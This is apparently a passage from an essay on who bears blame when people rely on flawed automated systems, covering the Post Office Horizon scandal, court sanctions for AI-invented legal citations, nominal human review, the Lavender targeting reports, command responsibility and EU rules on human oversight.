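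An investigator who did not know about Horizon's bugs might claim to have trusted it honestly, although many respectable sub-postmasters were reporting the same unexplained losses. People who knew about the bugs could not use that defence. In 2013, a barrister advising the Post Office warned that a Fujitsu engineer had given expert evidence without disclosing bugs he knew about. Withholding evidence against a system is worse than automation bias, and it can also cause automation bias in others, such as the juries, who had little reason to doubt Horizon because nobody had shown them its failures.

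The Post Office also had less excuse than the officer in *Herring*, who relied on another office's records. The Post Office owned the accounts, could demand answers from its supplier, and was both the alleged victim and the prosecutor. If the law had required it to prove before each trial that Horizon was reliable, it would have had a strong reason to check.

### Lawyers who cite invented cases

Lawyers have had the least success with this defence. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a personal injury suit against an airline, the plaintiff's lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers said he had not realised ChatGPT could make up cases, and that he had even asked it whether these were real. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He did not object to lawyers using AI, but he faulted these lawyers for continuing to defend the cases after their opponents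 and the court could not find them. He wrote that the matter would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem earlier.

The High Court in London heard two cases together in *Ayinde* (2025). In the first, a barrister representing a homeless man against Haringey Council had cited five non-existent cases. In the second, a solicitor had relied on his client's research, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The judges referred both lawyers to their regulators. They thought the barrister's conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings but decided against bringing them, partly because she was very junior and there were questions about her supervision.

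Court cases involving material that AI invented have become common. The French lawyer Charlotin keeps a database of the decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in December 2025, and Vaquill AI (2026) reports that it had reached 2,184 by 10 October 2026.

In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 for failing to check a brief that AI had largely written. According to Legal Newsline, she first denied using AI, then said she had used it only to improve her prose. The court suggested that she might have avoided the fine by accepting responsibility. AEI reports that the court also saw no excuse for ignorance after so many news stories and training sessions about invented cases, whereas the lawyer in *Mata* could say that the technology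 was new.

Other judges have imposed heavier penalties. In October 2026, a New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed his false citations. The judge had already ended the case as a sanction. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that the lawyer had given the other lawyers the "runaround" when they tried to collect the money.

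Courts are strict with lawyers mainly because AI-generated citations are easy to check. A lawyer can look up a case in a legal database and find out within minutes whether it exists. Checking 20 citations at three minutes each takes an hour. The lawyer doesn't need to understand how the AI works and, unlike a radiologist, has a definite answer to compare with the output. Checking whether a real case supports the argument takes longer, but reading cases is an ordinary part of a lawyer's job.

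The duty to check is also personal. A lawyer who signs a document in an American federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. *Kattom v. Bondi* (2026) states that this duty is the same whether or not a lawyer uses AI. Buying a specialist legal research tool does not transfer the duty either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues which found that these tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Courts have since fined lawyers who used them.

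The lawyer's role matters when courts decide on financial penalties. Of the 50 latest entries in the database on 8 May 2026, 18 involved lawyers and 28 involved people representing themselves. Both groups had trusted the same kind of system, but Charlotin lists a monetary penalty in nine of the lawyers' cases and in none of the others, where judges usually gave a warning or ignored the argument. Judges may be more lenient partly because people without lawyers tend to have less money, but these people have also broken a weaker duty, since they never promised the court any expertise.

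Even lawyers can reduce their punishment. In November 2026, a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules by filing a brief with invented cases. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third had received the brief at the last minute, so he had less time to prevent the error, but he took responsibility anyway.

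### What the outcomes depend on

| | Could the person relying on the system check it? | Had they been given reason for doubt? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Herring* | Yes, but the officer had no reason to distrust the record | No | Evidence allowed |
| Osorio's arrest | Yes, by looking for other evidence | Yes, according to his complaint, in the department's policy | Lawsuit against the detective continues |
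| *Loomis* | Only the information that went into the score | Later judges must receive written warnings | Sentence upheld |
| Post Office | Yes, by investigating Horizon | Yes, from sub-postmasters and known bugs | Convictions quashed |
| Invented citations | Yes, in minutes | Yes, and increasingly so since 2023 | Fines and referrals to regulators |

Courts have punished many lawyers personally for invented citations but seldom punish a detective for a wrong match, even though a wrong match can put an innocent person in jail for months, while an invented citation often only wastes time and money because the other side discovers it. Lawyers' errors are easier to prove, and judges can sanction lawyers directly without waiting for a victim to sue. The victim of a wrongful arrest has to find a lawyer, overcome qualified immunity and show what the detective knew.

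Lawyers have a stronger incentive to check a system's output than detectives do, when it should be the reverse. A lawyer who doesn't check risks a fine and a referral to a regulator, but a detective may risk very little by skipping investigative work, because a wrongful arrest mostly harms the suspect. Making the police pay for wrongful arrests would partly correct this imbalance, although personal fines could also make detectives reluctant to follow good leads.

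It also matters whether a court is judging the person or only the result. A court can quash a conviction because the evidence was unreliable without deciding that any investigator was to blame. In May 2026, Georgia's Supreme Court judged both the result and the person in the case of Hannah Payne, where a prosecutor's filings and a trial judge's order cited invented cases. It cancelled the order and suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. Under the American exclusionary rule, the two questions are linked, because whether evidence is admitted depends on how blameworthy the police were. In *Herring*, the officer had no legal right to make the arrest, but he had a good excuse, so the evidence was admitted and helped to convict the man.

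## The responsibility of organisations that set up the review

One of the three Delaware lawyers was not fined after receiving the brief at the last minute. Many reviewers work under similar time pressure every day, and their employer decides how many recommendations they receive and how long they have for each. If nobody in the reviewer's position could have caught an error, the people who designed the role have to explain why they assigned a reviewer to it.

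### How review becomes nominal

Review is nominal when the reviewer lacks the time, information or authority to change the outcome. An organisation can cause this without telling anyone to approve everything.

The simplest way an organisation can prevent proper review is to give reviewers too many cases. Suppose a benefits office's system produces 3,000 recommendations a day, and five reviewers each spend six hours a day checking them. That leaves 36 seconds for each recommendation. If a proper check takes six minutes, the team can do 300 a day and has to approve the other 2,700 more or less unread.

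The office can still choose which 300 files to check. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 4% of recommendations are wrong, and that the names on the two records differ in 60% of the wrong cases and 5% of the right ones. Reviewers who check 300 files at random will see about 12 of the day's 120 errors. If they catch 70% of the errors they see, they will correct about 8. If the office instead sends them the 216 files in which the names differ, they will see 72 errors and correct about 50. The improvement comes from the office's choice of files, since the reviewers are equally diligent in both cases.

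A short review can still be genuine, since comparing two names takes only a few seconds. But extra time does not help a reviewer who sees a risk score without seeing the wage record behind it, or whose supervisor never approves a rejection.

Targets and penalties are less visible. If managers count the files each reviewer closes, and rejecting takes longer than accepting, reviewers who accept more recommendations will look more productive. Penalties for overriding the system also encourage reviewers to accept its recommendations. Managers may not learn that anything is wrong if employees are afraid to report it. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* describes a survey by Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, in which three in ten employees did not feel safe reporting harmful AI behaviour because they feared retaliation.

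### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title phrase for people who take the blame when a complex system fails, although they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but in these cases the person protects the reputation of the technology.

One of her main examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. The operators mistakenly thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

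Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish accepts that the operators made it worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed, so they inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full throughout. The plant's managers kept the reactor running even though they had known about the clogging for weeks. They had also told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money, and after one such test somebody left a crucial valve closed.

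Elish's description is most accurate when other people had the information or control that the operator lacked. It therefore fits the British sub-postmasters better than it fits most reviewers. The sub-postmasters could not inspect Horizon, and the Post Office prosecuted them for the software's errors.

The idea of a moral crumple zone fits less well when the operator could easily have prevented the harm. Elish opens with the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Federal investigators later found that the driver had been looking at her phone, and criticised Uber for doing too little about automation complacency. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, because watching the road was her job and she was able to do it. But she alone faced criminal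 punishment for a lapse that her employer should have expected. An operator can therefore deserve some blame and still be a moral crumple zone, taking blame that belongs to others.

The operator is not always blamed. American investigators, for example, cleared the crew that shot down the Tornado. Elish has identified a common pattern, but investigators have to establish whether a particular accident follows it.

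### The Lavender reports

In April 2024, the Israeli sister publications +972 and Local Call described Lavender, an AI-based system that the Israeli military had been using in Gaza to identify people to kill (Fortune, 2024). *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) summarises the journalists' findings. Lavender scored Palestinians from 1 to 100 on how closely they resembled known militants, using clues such as membership of the same WhatsApp groups or frequent changes of phone. The army treated people above a shifting threshold as targets. The system marked as many as 37,000 men, and about 10% of its identifications were wrong.

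According to an extract in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists. It did not require them to check thoroughly why the system had chosen someone, or to examine the raw intelligence. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on a target, just to make sure it was a man.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It says the computer's output is only advisory and people make the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). In a statement quoted by The Conversation, it said analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. It also said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the military could attack.

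The two accounts are partly compatible, because an army can require independent examination and still leave its analysts no time for it. The 20-second figure comes from one anonymous source, so it may not describe everyone's practice. The Conversation also mentions an earlier report in which an Israeli intelligence officer said that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". Outsiders can't verify either claim. If the military has records of when analysts opened and approved each file, releasing them would settle much of the dispute.

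Arithmetic suggests that any lack of time was partly a choice. At 20 seconds each, one analyst could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five to six working weeks. At half an hour each, it would take 18,500 hours, or about a month's work for 115 people. Half an hour might still be too little, and trained analysts are scarce in a war, but a large army could probably find that many if it considered the task important enough. Scharf and Bazzy, however, quote an intelligence officer whose superiors kept demanding "more targets".

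Jovchevski and colleagues disagree with writers who treat Lavender as an example of automation bias. They argue that if the analysts lacked the time to verify a target, or to act on what they found, the resulting deaths were due to "wrongful use or malicious misuse" of the system. They do not say who misused it. The obvious answer is the commanders who set the procedure, since an analyst with 20 seconds per target has little say in how the army uses Lavender.

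This argument depends on whether analysts were limited to 20 seconds or had got into the habit of taking only that long. If they could have taken longer but didn't because Lavender was usually right, they were complacent, and the ordinary criticism of automation bias applies to them. The source's words are consistent with either possibility. An army can also cause the habit by dropping the requirement to check. Training might help complacent analysts, but it would do nothing for analysts who have no time.

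### Outdated intelligence and the school strike in Iran

Armies now use AI to find targets, but a strike on the wrong building can have other causes. Later reporting on a 2026 strike on a school in southern Iran pointed to outdated intelligence. It would be wrong to count those deaths as a result of automation bias without evidence that someone accepted a system's recommendation when they could have known better.

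If the reporting is right, the failure resembles the one in *Herring*, where an officer relied on a warrant that a court had recalled. A reviewer who rereads an old file more carefully will reach the same wrong answer, whether a person or a program compiled it. The reviewer needs something new, such as a recent photograph of the site, or at least a date showing how old the information is. Whoever maintains the records and decides what appears on the screen is responsible for providing these. A reviewer who saw an old date and approved the target anyway would have much less of an excuse.

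### Command responsibility

Commanders who knowingly order a crime are guilty of ordering it. If they gave no such order but failed to stop their subordinates, prosecutors can turn to *command responsibility*, also known as superior responsibility. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, sets out its three elements:

- The superior had effective control over the people who committed the crime, which means the practical ability to prevent or punish it.
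- The superior knew about the crime or, in the case of a military commander before the International Criminal Court (ICC), should have known about it.
- The superior failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it.

The doctrine appeals to critics of military AI because, under its second element, a commander can be guilty without intending the crime. The standard is higher for civilian superiors, who must have consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated a crime.

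Spadaro argues that a commander can't be responsible for an autonomous weapon as if it were a soldier. Commanders can rely on soldiers to have common sense and a basic morality, and can threaten them with punishment. A commander can only reprogram a weapon or switch it off, which is the kind of control a person has over a tool. Commanders must also punish crimes or report them to the authorities, and nobody can punish a machine or report it to them.

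This objection matters less for a decision-support system, because the analyst who approves the target is an ordinary human subordinate. Spadaro's other objection still applies. A superior is responsible under this doctrine only if a subordinate committed, or was about to commit, a complete crime, including its mental element. An analyst who sincerely believes a wrong recommendation usually lacks the required intent, so there is no crime for the commander to answer for. The effect on the commander depends on which plea succeeds for the analyst:

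| Analyst's plea | Can the commander still be liable for failing to prevent the act? |
|---|---|
| Justification | No, because the law permits the act |
| Excuse, such as duress | Yes, on a view that Spadaro discusses, because the act was still wrong |
| No mental element | No, because nobody below the commander committed a complete crime |

Unfortunately, the last row means that a commander who keeps analysts badly informed makes it easier for them to say honestly that they didn't know, and their ignorance then protects the commander too. Buchan and Tsagourias would avoid this by requiring only the outward act, such as an attack that hits civilians. They point out that superiors can be liable even when subordinates have an excuse. Spadaro replies that such excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine never has the required state of mind.

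Spadaro argues that the first known error puts both the commander and the operator on notice, and that the commander may then have to suspend use of the system until someone fixes it. Commanders should also make sure operators understand how the system can malfunction, and should get reports on the results of attacks.

For a decision-support system, those reports should include how often analysts reject its recommendations. Suppose a system is wrong 10% of the time and the analysts have rejected none of its last 1,000 recommendations. If they had caught even a fifth of the roughly 100 errors, they would have rejected about 20 recommendations. A commander who reads this report and changes nothing can hardly claim to have believed the review was working.

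### The proposal for "digital subordinates"

Scharf and Bazzy want courts to treat AI systems as "digital subordinates". Commanders would have to make sure that a system was properly designed and tested, just as they must train their soldiers, and they would have to step in when it went wrong. Any punishment would fall on people. Scharf and Bazzy would also count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders, because they influence which targets the system proposes and which the army attacks.

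They are right that programmers and officials make important decisions long before an analyst sees a name. But Spadaro's objections apply directly to this proposal, since a program can't commit a crime or stand trial for one. The proposal also stretches the idea of effective control, because a programmer who can rewrite the software usually has no power to call off an air strike or discipline a pilot.

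Counting operators as commanders is meant to extend blame upwards, but it could also backfire by making the person at the bottom easier to convict. An analyst who trusted Lavender in good faith is hard to convict as the attacker, but might be guilty as Lavender's "commander" because they should have known better.

Scharf and Bazzy's second proposal relies on accessory liability, which covers people who contribute to someone else's crime. In 2014, the ICC convicted Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, as an accessory to crimes committed during an attack on the village of Bogoro. He had supplied weapons and support, knowing what the attackers were likely to do. Scharf and Bazzy argue that officials who knowingly deploy a dangerous system could similarly be accessories, with the AI as a "digital co-perpetrator".

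The comparison is weak in an important respect, because Katanga helped a group of people who meant to commit crimes, whereas analysts and pilots who believe they are attacking fighters have no such purpose, and a program has no purpose of its own. At one point Scharf and Bazzy also extend liability to people who "should have known" that they were helping to bypass legal safeguards, a lower standard than the judges in Katanga's case required. They present their proposals as adaptations of existing law that need no new treaty. Avoiding a treaty is a practical advantage, since governments are unlikely to agree on one, but judges would be creating a lot of new law.

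A prosecutor might instead argue that the commander had the knowledge each analyst lacked. An analyst doesn't know whether a particular target is a civilian, but a commander who approves a list of 37,000 names with a 10% error rate can be practically certain that it includes civilians, perhaps 3,700 of them. It is uncertain whether this would be enough to convict, because any large campaign will hit some people by mistake, and the crime of attacking civilians requires an intent to make civilians the target. But a commander who knew the error rate and refused to allow a feasible check would be in a much worse position than one who faced unavoidable mistakes.

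Existing criminal law is enough for some cases. Scharf and Bazzy describe how the Israeli military used an experimental AI audio tool in late 2023 to estimate the location of Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander. Officers approved a strike despite internal warnings that it would require destroying several apartment buildings. It killed Biari and more than 125 civilians. The tool's estimate was evidently accurate enough, so the officers can't blame a wrong recommendation. They decided how many deaths to accept, and a court could judge that decision under the crime of knowingly causing clearly excessive civilian harm.

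### European rules on human review

The European Union's AI Act gives civilian organisations more specific duties. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output, reject that output, stop the system, and remain aware of "automation bias", which the article names. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

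These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act does not cover systems that armies use exclusively for military purposes, so it would not apply to a European version of Lavender.

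Naming automation bias in a law is useful because an employer can no longer treat it as one careless employee's unforeseeable weakness. But Vicente and Matute's mixed results with warnings suggest that awareness is a weak remedy. The Act also sets no minimum time per case. The benefits office that allows 36 seconds per file could train its reviewers well on automation bias and still make proper review impossible, although a regulator could argue that such reviewers lack the support the Act requires.

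Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when a contract requires the decision or the person explicitly consents to it, but even then the person can usually demand human intervention and contest the result.

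Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to add a nominal reviewer and claim that a human decided. European data protection authorities reject this in their guidance, which requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. If the review is only a formality, the decision is in effect still automated, and the reviewer's signature doesn't exempt the organisation from Article 22.

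The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar argument in December 2023. A bank had refused a loan to someone with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When the applicant asked for details, SCHUFA gave only general information about its method and argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could refuse to explain the score, and applicants would have to ask the bank, which didn't know how it had been calculated.

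The judges considered how much the score influenced the outcome as well as who formally made the decision. Their approach helps applicants, but it doesn't settle whether a bank employee who followed the score did anything wrong. A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that review is nominal, because if a system is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer will accept 99% of its recommendations. To find out whether reviewers are checking the recommendations, an organisation would need something like Neely's planted errors.

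### Whom workers blame

Workers tend to blame the organisation more than the employee. Human Resources Director's *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (2026) describes a September 2026 survey of 514 US workers by TRADESAFE, an American company that sells workplace safety equipment. The workers considered a safety procedure that contained a mistake. TRADESAFE told each of them at random that a person had written it, that an AI had drafted it and someone had reviewed it, or that an AI had drafted it and nobody had reviewed it.

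When the unreviewed AI draft led to a serious injury, 28% blamed the company's leaders, 28% blamed its safety department, and only 9% blamed the employee who had handled the document. The combined share for leaders and the safety department was 56%, compared with 49% when a person had written the procedure and 39% when someone had reviewed the AI's draft. If the three groups were about the same size, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 56% and 39%, but it could explain the gap between 56% and 49%.

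Adding a reviewer therefore made workers less likely to blame the company for the same mistake. That is reasonable if the review was genuine, because the company had taken a sensible precaution. But a company could also reduce the blame it receives by adding a reviewer who had no time to read the document.

Leaders may not know which kind of review they have. In the same survey, 74% of company leaders said that someone independently reviewed AI-drafted safety documents before use, but only 23% of safety professionals agreed. Only 18% of workers said that their workplace had a formal policy on who was accountable for errors in these documents. TRADESAFE has a commercial interest in workplace safety. The survey also concerned written procedures, which people usually have more time to check than a recommendation about a single case. The results do not show who deserves the blame, but they suggest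 that workers would not automatically put it on the employee closest to the error.

### Whether the organisation's guilt reduces the reviewer's

Blaming the employer does not reduce the reviewer's moral blame, though people often talk as if it did. If a doctor prescribes a drug to a patient with a known allergy and the pharmacist fails to check, neither is less guilty because the other was also at fault. Compensation is roughly a fixed amount to be divided between those responsible, because victims can normally recover a loss only once.

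An organisation's wrongdoing reduces the reviewer's guilt only to the extent that it limited what the reviewer could know or do. A caseworker with 36 seconds per file and no access to the wage records has a very good excuse for missing a difference between two names. Suppose instead that the caseworker had half an hour and both records, but the office had never tested its system. The office did something seriously wrong, but the caseworker could still have compared the names. A caseworker who knew the system was untested is more to blame, because they had a special reason to check.

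Reviewers who know that their review is nominal are harder to judge. Someone who marks 800 files a day as "reviewed" knows that they did not review most of them, and their signature misleads everyone who relies on it. Refusing to sign may achieve little if the employer finds a replacement, and complaining can be risky. But most reviewers could at least tell a manager in writing that they can't check the files properly. The manager then can't claim ignorance, and the reviewer has a much better excuse for the next error than a colleague who said nothing.

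How much a reviewer should risk by objecting depends on what an error would do to other people. A caseworker who fears losing their job can be forgiven for going along with hurried reviews if mistakes only delay payments by a day. An analyst who knows that one in ten names is wrong, and who approves 100 of them after checking only that they are men, can expect to have wrongly marked about ten people for death. If the reports about Lavender are accurate, the lack of time is a reason to blame the commanders heavily for every wrongful killing that their procedure made likely, but a poor excuse for an analyst who knew the error rate and kept approving names.
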